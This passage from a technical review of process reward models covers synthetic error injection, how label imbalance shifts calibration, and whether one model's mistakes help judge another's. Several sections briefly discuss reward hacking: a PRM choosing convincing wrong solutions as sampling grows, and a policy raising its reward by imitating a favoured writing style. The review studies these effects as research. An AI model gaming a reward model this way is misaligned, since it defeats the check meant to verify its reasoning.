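Leaving the later steps unchanged also creates a clue. Suppose the original third step finds x = 4 and the rewrite says x = 5, while the fourth step still uses 4. A model can find the changed step from the mismatch, without checking any mathematics. In a real solution, the wrong value would usually carry into later steps.

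In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, Chi and Wang (2026) remove this clue by working with formal logic. They build a correct chain of deductions, insert an error at a chosen step and recompute everything after it as if the wrong conclusion were true. For most error types, a symbolic prover checks that the wrong conclusion doesn't follow from the earlier steps. They then translate both chains into ordinary language, using the same names and background so that the wording differs as little as possible.

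Training on this data improved best-of-8 selection on logic problems. Compared with selection by the untrained base model, average accuracy rose from 52.8% to 59.1% with a Llama model and from 56.7% to 61.5% with a Qwen model. On the mathematics problems in ProcessBench, average F1 rose from 4.1 to 10.0 with 5,000 training examples and to 19.2 with 20,000, which is still very low. Chi and Wang acknowledge that their templates limit the variety of errors, and the move from logic to mathematics probably lowered the scores as well.

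Even realistic edits may not teach a model to recognize natural mistakes. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) inserted errors into worked solutions to four-digit multiplications and small Sudoku puzzles, then trained small models to announce each error and correct it. They compared how often the models recognized inserted errors with how often they recognized errors made by a version of the same model trained only on correct solutions.

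For Qwen2.5 on Sudoku, the recognition rate was 94% on inserted errors and 8% on the model's own. For Gemma 3 on multiplication, the rates were 83% and 20%. The inserted errors were realistic in themselves. In multiplication, at least 95% of the models' own errors appeared, digit for digit, among 10,000 samples from the program that produced the inserted ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that context matters, because a model makes particular mistakes in particular places and randomly placed copies don't teach it to notice them there.

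The drop could be smaller for PRMs, because a PRM usually judges another model's work and may not share that model's blind spots. APRM also has some protection against artificial clues, because its error-writing model gets no reward for a mistake that the PRM can recognize by its style. PRISM's mixed results do fit the pattern, though, with a clear improvement on the edited mistakes in PRMBench and almost none in F1 on the natural mistakes in ProcessBench.

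## What imbalance does to calibration and to the ranking of steps

Training on equal numbers of correct and incorrect steps lowers a PRM's scores, but it need not make the PRM better at telling the two apart. Under ideal conditions, one can calculate the shift in scores exactly, and changing the share of correct steps affects calibration but not the ranking of steps. Real training departs from these conditions in several ways, some of which also harm the ranking.

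### How the label share moves every score

If a PRM cannot tell a group of training steps apart, it gives them all the same score r. Their average cross-entropy loss is $-q\log r-(1-q)\log(1-r)$, where q is the share of them labelled correct, and this loss is lowest at r = q. Because q depends partly on how common correct steps are in the whole training set, the best score does too.

Bayes' theorem separates that influence from the evidence in the step itself. Let x be the step together with its problem and the steps before it, and let a be the share of correct steps in the training set. Then

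$$\log\frac{r}{1-r}=\log\frac{P(x\mid\text{correct})}{P(x\mid\text{incorrect})}+\log\frac{a}{1-a}$$

The left side is the log-odds of the score. The ratio of the two P terms measures how much more typical x is of correct steps than of incorrect ones, and it doesn't depend on a. If the share of correct steps changes from a to b and nothing else changes, the log-odds of every score shift by

$$\log\frac{b}{1-b}-\log\frac{a}{1-a}$$

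Adding the same constant to every step's log-odds doesn't change their order, so the AUC stays the same, but the scores can change a lot. In PRM800K, 73.1% of the steps are correct by OpenAI's count, so balancing the labels would shift the log-odds by about −1.0. A score of 0.80 would fall to about 0.60, because its odds of 4 to 1 would be divided by 2.72, the odds of a correct step in the training set, to give 1.47 to 1. For a set with 98% correct steps, the shift is −3.9.

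| Score before balancing | After balancing, if 73.1% of steps were correct | After balancing, if 98% were correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.28 |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.67 |

A threshold of 0.5 after balancing accepts the same steps as a threshold of 0.731 did before. Balanced training can therefore lower the false positive rate without improving discrimination.

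Statisticians have long changed the class balance on purpose and corrected for this shift afterward. In *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, King and Zeng (2001) studied wars between pairs of countries. Their data had one observation for each pair in each year, and only 1,042 of the 303,814 observations were wars. They recommended collecting all the wars and a small random sample of the peaceful observations, then correcting the estimates for the true share of wars. With one of their methods, called prior correction, a 90% chance of war from a model trained on equal numbers of both becomes about 3%. Count Bayesie's *Prior Probability in Logistic Regression* makes the same point for machine learning, that the class balance of the training set acts as the model's prior, which one can update after training.

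### A test with patient data

The rebalancing experiments on PRMs reported best-of-N accuracy or F1, neither of which separates calibration from discrimination. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Tipping the Balance*, but for clinical risk models. They used ten datasets with 605,842 patients in total, in which the outcome being predicted occurred in between 1.85% and 35% of cases. They retrained each model after changing only the class distribution of the training data, and tested it on data with the original distribution.

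Balancing the classes by copying rare cases lowered the AUC by 0.002. SMOTE, which creates artificial rare cases by interpolating between real ones, lowered it by 0.01. Discarding common cases lowered it by 0.004, but that change was not statistically significant. The Brier score rose by 0.029 to 0.080, so the predicted probabilities became clearly worse while the ranking hardly changed.

These results fit the derivation well. But the models, which included logistic regression and boosted decision trees, used tables of measurements such as age and blood glucose. A language model that reads a proof has far more ways to fit its training data badly, so the results don't show that PRMs behave the same way.

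### Why the ranking of solutions can still change

Lightman and colleagues ranked whole solutions by multiplying their step scores. With this method, a shift in the step scores that preserves the order of the steps can still reverse the order of the solutions.

Suppose one solution has two steps that each score 0.70 and another has five that each score 0.87. Multiplying the step scores gives 0.490 and 0.498, so the longer solution ranks higher. Moving from a set with 73.1% correct steps to a balanced one lowers the step scores to 0.46 and 0.71. The products become 0.213 and 0.182, so the shorter solution ranks higher.

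The ranking changes more when the scores are moderate. For scores near 1, the shift multiplies each step's distance from 1 by about 2.7, which raises every step's penalty by nearly the same factor and leaves the ranking mostly intact. For lower scores, the penalty grows by a smaller factor. In the example, the logarithm of the score becomes 2.4 times as large for the steps at 0.87 but only 2.2 times as large for those at 0.70, and the five steps at 0.87 lose more in total than the steps at 0.70.

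The correct ranking depends on the policy. When labelling stops at the first error, the PRM learns the probability that a step is correct given that all earlier steps are correct. The product of well-calibrated step scores is therefore the probability that the solution contains no errors. A developer who multiplies step scores should therefore calibrate them to the share of steps that the policy gets right.

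Scoring each solution by its lowest step score avoids the problem. The longer solution ranks higher both before the shift (0.87 against 0.70) and after it (0.71 against 0.46). Averaging the step scores can still reverse the ranking. Two steps at 0.78 have a higher average than a pair at 0.95 and 0.55 (0.78 against 0.75), but after the same shift the first pair averages 0.57 and the second 0.59.

### When discrimination suffers

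An imbalanced set can contain too few incorrect steps. Allison (2012), in *Logistic Regression for Rare Events*, argues that the problem is the small number of rare cases rather than their small share of the data. He considers 20 events among 1,000 cases a problem, 200 among 10,000 possibly acceptable, and 2,000 among 100,000 plenty, although the share is 2% each time. PRM800K has more than 90,000 incorrect steps, so it should be safe by this standard. But Allison's numbers are for ordinary regressions, and a PRM developer can't use them to work out how many examples of each kind of mistake a language model needs.

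King and Zeng show that logistic regression underestimates the probability of rare events when the data contain too few of them, sometimes noticeably even with thousands of observations. For a PRM trained mostly on correct steps, errors are the rare event, so the same bias would make its scores too high. This could explain the overcredit that Agrawal and colleagues describe, but King and Zeng's result is for regressions with few variables, and the size of the bias in a fine-tuned language model is unknown.

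Limited training has a similar effect, because imbalance slows the learning of the difference between the classes. Suppose a PRM starts by giving every step the same score, a, equal to the share of correct steps. The average gradient for the weights of its output layer is then

$$a(1-a)\left(\mu_{\text{incorrect}}-\mu_{\text{correct}}\right)$$

where each $\mu$ is the average internal representation of the steps in that class. The factor $a(1-a)$ is 0.25 for a balanced set, 0.20 at 73.1% correct and 0.02 at 98%. At 98%, the PRM therefore starts to separate the classes about 13 times more slowly, although optimizers that rescale gradients offset part of the difference. At 73.1%, the gradient is still 79% as large as in a balanced set. This may help explain why oversampling did so little for Athena, whose training set was 79% correct.

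Wrong labels do more damage when one class is rare. Suppose an annotator marks 2% of correct steps as incorrect and makes no other mistakes. In a balanced set, about 2% of the "incorrect" labels are then wrong. If 98% of the steps are correct, about half of those labels are wrong. Copying the rare examples doesn't help, since it copies the wrong labels too.

Labelling errors can also reverse the ranking of two steps if the errors are more common on some problems than on others. Suppose that on one problem the completer sometimes recovers, and the hard Monte Carlo rule gives wrong steps a positive label 57% of the time, as in the earlier example. If correct steps always get a positive label, a step on that problem with a 60% chance of being correct gets one 83% of the time. On a problem where the completer never recovers, a step with a 75% chance of being correct gets a positive label only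 75% of the time. Even a perfectly trained PRM would score the step less likely to be correct higher, and changing the label share would not fix that.

The derivation also assumes that only the number of incorrect steps changes. King and Zeng warn against breaking this assumption by comparing liver cancer patients from a local hospital with a random sample of people who don't have the disease. The two groups also differ in how readily they seek health care, so a model may learn to predict that instead of the disease. Adding a weaker model's mistakes to a strong model's correct steps carries the same risk.

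The shift therefore applies only to rebalancing that copies, discards or reweights steps at random within each class. Selecting convincing wrong answers, as OpenAI did, using mistakes from another model, and constructing errors all change the kind of incorrect step as well as the number. The change in kind may improve or worsen discrimination, and no constant can correct the scores afterwards.

Balancing the labels within each problem removes a constant that differs from problem to problem, so it can change how steps from different problems compare. Steps from the same problem keep their order, and best-of-N compares only solutions to the same problem.

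### What rebalancing repairs and how to correct the scores

Balancing helps most when training is short or the imbalance is extreme, because it strengthens the early gradient that separates the classes. It also makes 0.5 a more useful threshold for catching errors.

Training a PRM on a balanced set means its scores no longer match how often steps are correct in the policy's solutions. Suppose 95% of the policy's steps are correct, but the PRM was trained on equal numbers of correct and incorrect steps. A score of 0.60 corresponds to odds of 1.5 to 1 that a step is correct. Multiplying by the policy's odds of 19 to 1 gives 28.5 to 1, so a step with that score is correct about 97% of the time. A step is equally likely to be right or wrong when its score is 0.05.

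A developer can correct this after training by adding the log-odds that a step from the policy is correct, 2.9 in this example, to the log-odds of every score. The developer has to estimate the policy's share of correct steps, but not very precisely. If people check 400 random steps and find 20 errors, the true share is probably between 93% and 97%, which would correct a score of 0.60 to between about 0.95 and 0.98.

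Another method is to weight the training examples. According to its documentation, Zelig, a statistics package that implements King and Zeng's methods, offers both methods. *Rare Events*, a page of statistical code, computes each class's weight as its true share divided by its share in the training sample. If 95% of the policy's steps are correct and the training set is balanced, correct steps get a weight of 1.9 and incorrect steps get 0.1. This weighting makes sense if the developer discarded correct steps to save computation, but it would cancel the effect of copying incorrect steps to give them more influence.

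Neither correction is guaranteed to work perfectly. Andersen and colleagues cite simulations by Carriero and colleagues in which standard recalibration could not fully repair models trained on balanced data. A single constant also fails if the policy's mistakes differ in kind from those in the training set.

### Two kinds of overconfidence

A PRM can overrate the chance that a step is correct, or the chance that a given policy will finish the solution correctly from that step. These two chances can be very different. Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, solves 0.4% of the problems from two recent years of AIME, an American mathematics competition. If it writes a correct opening step for one of these problems, a PRM score of 0.99 accurately estimates the chance that the step is correct, but overestimates the model's chance of solving the problem by almost 1.

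The shift in the log-odds applies to both, though "correct" means something different in each. But when the score is a forecast of success, a single score can't be accurate for two policies with different success rates from the same step.

Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, measured overconfidence of the second kind by comparing scores from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B with success rates. Six policies wrote solutions, and the researchers used Monte Carlo continuations by the same policy to estimate the success rate from each point in a solution.

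To correct the scores, Park and colleagues fine-tuned the PRM on 500 problems from the MATH training set, with eight solutions per problem and eight continuations from each point. They replaced its single output with estimates of the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of the success rate. The training loss for a quantile $\beta$ is

$$\beta\max(0,\tilde p-\hat r)+(1-\beta)\max(0,\hat r-\tilde p)$$

where $\tilde p$ is the measured success rate and $\hat r$ the estimate. At the 10% quantile, an overestimate costs nine times as much as an equally large underestimate. The PRM therefore learns a cautious value that the true rate should exceed about 90% of the time.

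The table shows how the correction changed the positive Brier score. This score is the mean squared error with every underestimate counted as zero, so it measures only overestimation. Accuracy is the share of problems that the policy solves in one attempt.

| Policy | Accuracy on MATH-500 | Positive Brier score on MATH-500 | Accuracy on AIME | Positive Brier score on AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6% | 0.223 → 0.047 | 0.4% | 0.192 → 0.0005 |
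| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6% | 0.177 → 0.099 | 2.7% | 0.223 → 0.035 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 67.3% | 0.114 → 0.055 | 7.8% | 0.371 → 0.030 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 69.7% | 0.131 → 0.107 | 9.3% | 0.322 → 0.053 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 75.6% | 0.106 → 0.058 | 14.1% | 0.402 → 0.034 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79.9% | 0.085 → 0.053 | 8.9% | 0.282 → 0.066 |

The correction reduced overestimation for every policy on both sets. But one measure of calibration error, which gives every score range equal weight, became slightly worse for the two 7B policies on MATH-500.

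Part of the original overestimate may come from comparing a step's correctness with a policy's chance of success from that step. The Qwen team filtered its labels with a judge that assessed the steps directly, so a high score may accurately describe a correct step even when a weak policy is likely to fail.

### Why success forecasts matter for sampling

Calibration has a practical use here, because the success rate determines how many solutions a policy needs to write. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the number of attempts needed for at least one success with probability C is about

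$$N=\frac{\log(1-C)}{\log(1-p)}$$

For C = 0.99, the formula gives 44 attempts at p = 0.1 and seven at p = 0.5. Park and colleagues used it to choose the number of solutions per problem, up to 64. They took the 10% quantile as a cautious estimate of p and used the original PRM to select among the solutions.

With the uncorrected scores, the formula set an average of 1.04 solutions per MATH-500 problem, so best-of-N rarely had more than one solution to choose from. Llama-3.2-1B got 22.8% of the answers right, compared with 47.6% when it always wrote 64 solutions. With the corrected scores, it got 46.2% right while writing 64% as many solutions. R1-Qwen-7B reached 85.7% with 31% of the solutions, compared with 86.4% with all of them. On AIME, most policies still needed more than 90% of the full number.

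With an average of 1.04 attempts, the PRM's uncorrected score must have been at least 0.99 on nearly every problem before the policy had written anything, because the formula gives a single attempt only if p is that high. This is an odd use of a PRM, since there is no step to judge yet.

Good calibration and good ranking don't always go together. Park and colleagues found that another PRM, ReasonEval-7B, was already fairly well calibrated but selected solutions badly. With R1-Llama-8B as the policy, best-of-64 accuracy on MATH-500 was 53.0% using ReasonEval-7B, lower than the 67.3% from a single attempt. It was 82.4% using the Qwen PRM, despite that PRM's inflated scores.

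### Optimal transport and a cautious ensemble

Quantile regression estimates each quantile separately, so its estimate of the 60% quantile can come out below its estimate of the 50% quantile. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) avoids this with conditional optimal transport. Optimal transport turns one distribution into another with the least total movement. For distributions of single numbers, it matches their quantiles in order, so the estimates can't cross. "Conditional" means that the mapping depends on the PRM's internal representation of the solution so far, so it can adjust the same score by different amounts for different solutions.

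The experiments used the same calibration data, six policies and Qwen PRM as Park and colleagues. On average, the method reduced the Brier score by 43.6% on MATH-500 and 65.9% on AIME, while the paper's version of quantile regression reduced it by 24.7% and 46.9%. The MATH-500 results include problems from the training data, so the AIME results are better evidence. Even on AIME, the expected calibration error stayed between 0.30 and 0.42 for five of the six policies. The uncorrected errors differ from those Park and colleagues reported for the same policies, so the two papers' figures are not comparable.

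Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald acknowledge that their method depends on how well the original PRM ranks solutions. With ReasonEval-7B as the PRM and Qwen-2.5-7B as the policy, the method worsened the Brier score on MATH-500 from 0.143 to 0.216.

Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split the error in a success forecast into two parts:

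$$r-q_{\text{policy}}=(r-q_{\text{completer}})+(q_{\text{completer}}-q_{\text{policy}})$$

Here r is the PRM's score, and the two q terms are the success rates of the completer (the model that supplied the training labels) and of the policy in use. If the PRM's score is 0.85 and the success rates are 80% for the completer and 30% for the policy, then 0.05 of the error comes from the PRM and 0.50 from the difference between the completer and the policy.

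BayesianPRM has 20 output heads, each with its own score. A small network, trained on held-out data, gives more weight to the heads that best predict how many continuations succeed. A second adjustment then favours the lower scores. If two heads have equal weight and score a step 0.9 and 0.8, this adjustment gives the lower score 88% of the weight, so the combined score is 0.81 rather than 0.85.

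Qiao and colleagues tested the method on four sets of problems with images, using InternVL3-8B as the policy. Compared with an ordinary PRM, it lowered the average Brier score from 0.209 to 0.173 and the positive Brier score from 0.195 to 0.148. The difference between the two measures, which is the squared error from underestimates, rose from about 0.015 to 0.026, so some of the improvement came from replacing overestimates with underestimates. Best-of-16 accuracy rose from 55.0% to 56.5%. Qiao and colleagues averaged the step scores, so a uniform shift could hardly have produced this gain, but their adjustment varies from step to step.

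The second adjustment works only where the heads disagree. If all 20 heads score a step 0.95, the adjusted score is also 0.95, even if the policy almost always fails from that step. The adjustment also uses no information about the policy, whereas Park and colleagues collected new continuations from each policy.

### A weaker policy or too many correct labels?

These studies attribute the overestimates mainly to policies weaker than the model used to produce the training labels, and to harder or unfamiliar problems. None of them traces the overestimates to label imbalance.

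There is strong evidence that the policy matters. The formula assigned the same average number of solutions to all six of Park and colleagues' policies, because the PRM's only input before the first step is the problem. But the policies' accuracy on MATH-500 ranged from 22.6% to 79.9%. The training labels were the same for all of them, so they can't explain the differences between policies.

Qiao and colleagues tested this more directly by training a PRM on VisualPRM400K-v1.1, in which more than 96% of the steps are positive under the hard rule. On held-out problems similar to the training problems, with success rates estimated using the same models that had labelled the training data, the PRM's errors centred on zero. When a weaker 2B model wrote the continuations, the PRM's scores were too high on average. So a large surplus of positive labels doesn't produce overestimates by itself. The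 derivation predicts this, since the held-out data had about the same mix of labels as the training data.

A weaker policy can't be the whole explanation, though. Park and colleagues say that overestimation on MATH-500 was greatest for the least accurate policies. But on AIME the pattern nearly reversed, and R1-Qwen-7B, the most accurate policy, had the highest positive Brier score. Perhaps the weakest models' mistakes are easy for the PRM to detect, while stronger models write wrong solutions that look convincing. In Qiao and colleagues' main tests, the policy was also newer than the InternVL2.5 models that labelled the data, so it was not obviously weaker.

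Label imbalance could still contribute to calibration error on unfamiliar problems. A PRM that can't judge a step may predict the average of its training labels. In VisualPRM400K-v1.1, continuations succeed 86% of the time on average, while InternVL3-8B solves only 30% of the problems in MathVision, one of the four test sets. Predicting that average would overestimate InternVL3-8B's success on MathVision by more than 50 percentage points, whichever model had supplied the labels. One could test this by training the same PRM on two random subsamples with different average success rates, then comparing its calibration error and AUC on unfamiliar problems with the policy held fixed.

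## Whether one model's mistakes help to judge another

A PRM that overrates every step of a weaker policy by a similar amount can still choose the best of that policy's solutions. Its choices get worse only if it ranks the steps badly, which can happen when the policy makes mistakes unlike those in the training data. Developers who mix generators hope to prevent this by covering a wider range of errors.

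But mixing generators also makes the label correlate with the model that wrote the step. A weak model contributes most of the incorrect steps and a strong one most of the correct ones, so the PRM can predict many labels from writing style. Any mixture of generators with unequal error rates carries this risk, including the GPT-3.5 and Abel-7B solutions that Li, Liang and colleagues combined for PSPO.

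### A classifier that recognizes only the author

Suppose a strong model and a weak model each write 1,000 steps, and 50 of the strong model's steps and 400 of the weak model's are wrong. A classifier that doesn't check the mathematics gives every step by the strong model a score of 0.95 and every step by the weak model a score of 0.60.

To find its AUC on the pooled steps, draw one correct and one incorrect step at random. The correct one comes from the strong model 61% of the time (950 of 1,550), and the incorrect one comes from the weak model 89% of the time (400 of 450). When both happen, the correct step scores higher. When both steps have the same author, the scores tie, which counts half:

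$$\text{AUC}=\frac{950}{1550}\cdot\frac{400}{450}+\frac12\left(\frac{950}{1550}\cdot\frac{50}{450}+\frac{600}{1550}\cdot\frac{400}{450}\right)\approx 0.75$$

The classifier gives all steps from the same model the same score, so its AUC within each model is 0.50. It is perfectly calibrated on the pooled steps. Its cross-entropy loss is 0.44, compared with 0.53 for a classifier that predicts the overall share of correct steps every time, so training rewards it for recognizing which model wrote each step.

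A real PRM would combine this cue with evidence from the step itself. The odds that a step is correct are 19 to 1 for the strong model and 1.5 to 1 for the weak one. Suppose a doubtful step has features that are five times as common in incorrect steps as in correct ones. Its score is then 0.79 if it reads like the strong model's work and 0.23 if it reads like the weak model's. With a threshold of 0.5, the PRM accepts the step only in the strong model's style. In reinforcement learning, a policy could raise its reward by imitating that style.

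Knowing which model wrote a solution helps a PRM choose between solutions from both models. Usually, though, all the solutions come from one policy, so this doesn't help. Developers should therefore measure how well the PRM distinguishes correct from incorrect reasoning within each model's solutions. Best-of-N with a single policy does this automatically. ProcessBench pools solutions from several models, but a PRM must find the exact first error, which it can't do just by knowing which model wrote the solution.

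### How to stop the author from predicting the label

The simplest remedy is to use the same proportion of correct and incorrect steps from every generator. To match the weak model's 40% share of incorrect steps, a developer could keep all 50 of the strong model's mistakes and only 75 of its 950 correct steps. The developer could also keep all the steps and give the strong model's mistakes 12.7 times the weight, but those 50 steps would then have a very large influence. Collecting more of the strong model's mistakes is better if the budget allows.

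The PRM needs correct and incorrect steps written by the same model on the same problem. If the strong model always solves a problem and the weak one always fails, the training data contain both labels for that problem, but the PRM could predict them by recognizing which model wrote the steps. A pairwise loss can meet this requirement by comparing only steps that the same model wrote to continue the same partial solution, because the model's style then doesn't distinguish them.

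To check whether the remedy worked, a developer can leave one generator out of training and measure the AUC on that generator's solutions alone. A low value could mean that the PRM has learned the styles of its training sources, or that this generator's mistakes are hard to detect. Training a comparison PRM with that generator included helps to distinguish these explanations.

### Splitting one training set by generator

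*PRM-BAS* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct test of matching the generator to the policy. The team trained a PRM for problems with images on about 300,000 questions, with solutions from Qwen2-VL-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Each "step" is a 30-token segment, labeled with the share of continuations from it that succeed.

The data already include some protection against author recognition. The generator proposed several next steps at each point in a solution, and the researchers grouped these by whether their success rate was above or below one half. For each step in the smaller group, they kept at most three from the larger one. If all the steps fell in one group, they kept up to three. They also added a pairwise loss between steps whose success rates differed by more than 0.3.

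They then trained a separate PRM on each generator's solutions and used these PRMs to guide Qwen2-VL-7B in a search that keeps many partial solutions at first and fewer later. The table also includes the policy's single-attempt accuracy.

| Training solutions | MathVista | MathVision | ChartQA | M3CoT | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No PRM, one attempt | 58.2% | 16.3% | 83.0% | 57.8% | 53.8% |
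| Qwen2-VL-7B | 67.2% | 22.8% | 86.0% | 73.1% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 65.2% | 23.4% | 85.4% | 70.4% | 61.1% |
| Both | 67.2% | 23.4% | 86.7% | 72.3% | 62.4% |

The policy's own solutions gave better results than the other model's on three of the four sets, and adding the other model's solutions raised the average by only 0.1 points. Hu and colleagues conclude that the training data should come from the policy that the PRM will guide. But the other model's solutions alone gave 86% of the improvement over a single attempt. Most of what the PRM learned from one model was useful for the other, at least within the Qwen family.

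Hu and colleagues don't give the sizes of the two subsets, so the difference of 1.2 points could partly reflect the amount of data. They also didn't repeat the comparison with Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the policy. If Qwen2.5-VL-7B's solutions were better training data for that policy, the likely cause would be the match between the policy and the model that wrote the solutions. If Qwen2-VL-7B's solutions were better for both policies, they would be better training data in general. All the PRMs also started from Qwen2-VL-7B, which may make that model's solutions easier for them to judge.

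Tests on models that contributed no training solutions suggest that the model family matters more. The results are averages over the same four sets, using the PRM trained on both generators.

| Policy | Wrote training solutions | One attempt | With the PRM | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | yes | 53.8% | 62.4% | 8.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | yes | 62.0% | 66.4% | 4.4 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | no | 43.5% | 54.8% | 11.3 |
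| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | no | 54.1% | 60.7% | 6.6 |
| InternVL2-2B | no | 43.4% | 50.9% | 7.5 |
| InternVL2-8B | no | 53.9% | 56.9% | 3.0 |

Weaker policies have more room to improve, so the fairest comparisons are between policies that start at about the same accuracy. Of the three that start near 54%, the Qwen model that wrote training solutions gained 8.6 points, the Qwen model that did not gained 6.6, and the InternVL model, which also did not, gained 3.0. The two 2B models also start at similar accuracy, and the Qwen model gained 3.8 points more than the InternVL model.

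The PRM improved every unfamiliar policy, but the InternVL models gained less. Hu and colleagues attribute this to InternVL's output style, which was absent from the PRM's training data. They didn't test this by rewriting InternVL's solutions in Qwen's style. The InternVL models may also produce fewer correct candidates for the search to find, or may make different kinds of mistakes.

### Earlier tests on stronger policies

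In *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) had already found smaller gains across models, using text-only models that are now old. They built two training sets, one with Mistral-MetaMath-7B and one with DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct, each with about 1.5 million step labels. In each set, the same model wrote the solutions and the 16 continuations from each step. They then trained a PRM based on Llama-3.1-8B on each set and applied it to both the generator and a stronger model.

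Their method, ER-PRM, uses a label between the soft and hard Monte Carlo labels. If a fraction s of the continuations succeeds, the label is

$$r=\frac1\eta\log\left(1-s+s\,e^{\eta}\right)$$

With a small $\eta$, a step's label is close to its success rate, while a very large $\eta$ makes the label nearly 1 whenever any continuation succeeds. In the main experiments, $\eta$ was 2 for the Mistral data and 10 for the DeepSeek data. A step with four successful continuations out of 16 would therefore get a label of 0.48 in the Mistral data and 0.86 in the DeepSeek data, so comparisons between the two sets don't isolate the effect of the generator.

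The last column of the table gives the share of the policy's single-attempt errors that best-of-64 removed.

| Generator | Policy | Problems | One attempt | Best-of-64 | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-MetaMath-7B | the same model | GSM8K | 78.1% | 89.5% | 52% |
| Mistral-MetaMath-7B | DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL | GSM8K | 88.2% | 90.7% | 21% |
| Mistral-MetaMath-7B | the same model | MATH-500 | 29.4% | 41.3% | 17% |
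| Mistral-MetaMath-7B | DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL | MATH-500 | 51.0% | 57.0% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | the same model | MATH-500 | 42.8% | 53.5% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | OpenMath2-Llama3.1-8B | MATH-500 | 66.2% | 70.4% | 12% |

A weaker model's mistakes were clearly useful for judging a stronger one, but the gains were smaller. On MATH-500, much of the difference disappears after adjusting for how few errors the stronger policies make. A large gap remains on GSM8K, although the problems that a strong policy still gets wrong may be harder to judge. Zhang and colleagues didn't train a PRM on the stronger policy's own solutions, which would have been the right comparison.

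They suspect that the PRM learned the weak model's limitations. It would score a step low if the weak model couldn't finish the solution from there, even if a stronger model could. This is the reverse of the overconfidence about weaker policies, and it has more to do with the completer than with the model that made the mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues also report reward hacking, by which they mean that sampling more solutions gives the PRM more chances to choose a convincing wrong one. With OpenMath2-Llama3.1-8B as the policy, ER-PRM's accuracy stayed between 70.3% and 70.5% from best-of-8 to best-of-64. A PRM trained on ordinary soft labels peaked at 69.3% with 16 solutions and fell to 68.3% with 64. This one-point drop exceeds the standard deviations between runs (0.8 and 0.5 points), but not by enough to be strong evidence.

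An outcome reward model transferred less well to a different policy. It was trained on Mistral solutions, and when it chose among 64 solutions from DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL, accuracy on GSM8K was 88.1%, no better than a single attempt. With the Mistral policy, accuracy was still rising at 64 solutions.

Reward hacking can also occur with a familiar policy. When a 1B PRM trained on Mistral data was used with the same Mistral policy, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 37.0% to 36.3% as the number of solutions rose from 16 to 64. With a 3B PRM and the same data and policy, accuracy kept improving. The size of the PRM can therefore matter even when the generator and the policy match.

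### Two reward models and three policies

If one training set just has better labels, its PRM should do better with every policy. If instead each PRM does better with a different policy, that is better evidence that the match between training solutions and policy matters. Two PRMs from RLHFlow, a project that publishes reward models, allow this comparison. Both start from Llama-3.1-8B, but one was trained on Mistral solutions and the other on DeepSeek solutions. Yuan and colleagues tested both on 500 MATH problems in 2024. The middle columns of the table show the results averaged over best-of-4, best-of-16 and best-of-64.

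| Policy | Mistral data, average | DeepSeek data, average | Mistral data, best-of-64 | DeepSeek data, best-of-64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 24.9% | 21.8% | 30.2% | 25.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.5% | 54.8% | 50.6% | 55.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 71.0% | 70.7% | 71.2% | 73.0% |

Both PRMs average 49.1% over all nine results, but they differ by about three points, in opposite directions, for the two smaller policies. The PRM trained on Mistral data was better for the Mistral policy, as expected from the matching argument. Three points is only 15 of the 500 problems, so the reversal is suggestive but not conclusive.

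Neither PRM was trained on Llama solutions, so the DeepSeek data's advantage with Llama 3.1 8B needs another explanation. The generator and the policy may need to be similar in strength. The Mistral policy solved only 9.6% of the problems in one attempt, while Llama 3.1 8B solved 44.6%. A stronger generator's mistakes may be more like those of a stronger policy, regardless of model family.

Sun and colleagues' FreePRM paper lists ProcessBench results that fit this explanation weakly. The PRM trained on Mistral data had the higher F1 on GSM8K (50.4 against 38.8). The one trained on DeepSeek data led by 0.4 to 3.1 points on each of the three harder sets, where both PRMs scored below 35.

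Yuan and colleagues also replaced half of the eight Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solutions per problem with solutions from the base model, the version before instruction tuning. Average accuracy across the nine results in their table fell from 50.4% to 49.9%. It fell by about one point for the two smaller policies and rose by 0.6 points for the 70B policy. Mixing solutions from the two models thus gave no consistent benefit, but the models were closely related, and this PRM was trained on labels for whole solutions.

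### Transfer from mathematics to code

A PRM can also be useful when its training data covered neither the model that wrote the solutions nor their subject. *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* trained one 72B PRM on mathematics and another on code, then had each choose among programs written by three Qwen models. The mathematics data came from PRM800K and Math-Shepherd. The next table shows averages over four programming benchmarks.

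| Policy | One attempt | Mathematics PRM | Code PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 54.1% | 60.0% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 60.8% | 65.2% | 64.3% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 61.5% | 65.5% | 65.2% |

The mathematics PRM was at least as good on average, even though its training data contained no programs. This counts against the view that a PRM needs mistakes from the same policy. However, its ability to find programming errors may not have come from the mathematical mistakes, because the 72B model had already learned a lot about code before it was trained as a PRM. The code labels may also have been less reliable, since they came from a language model.

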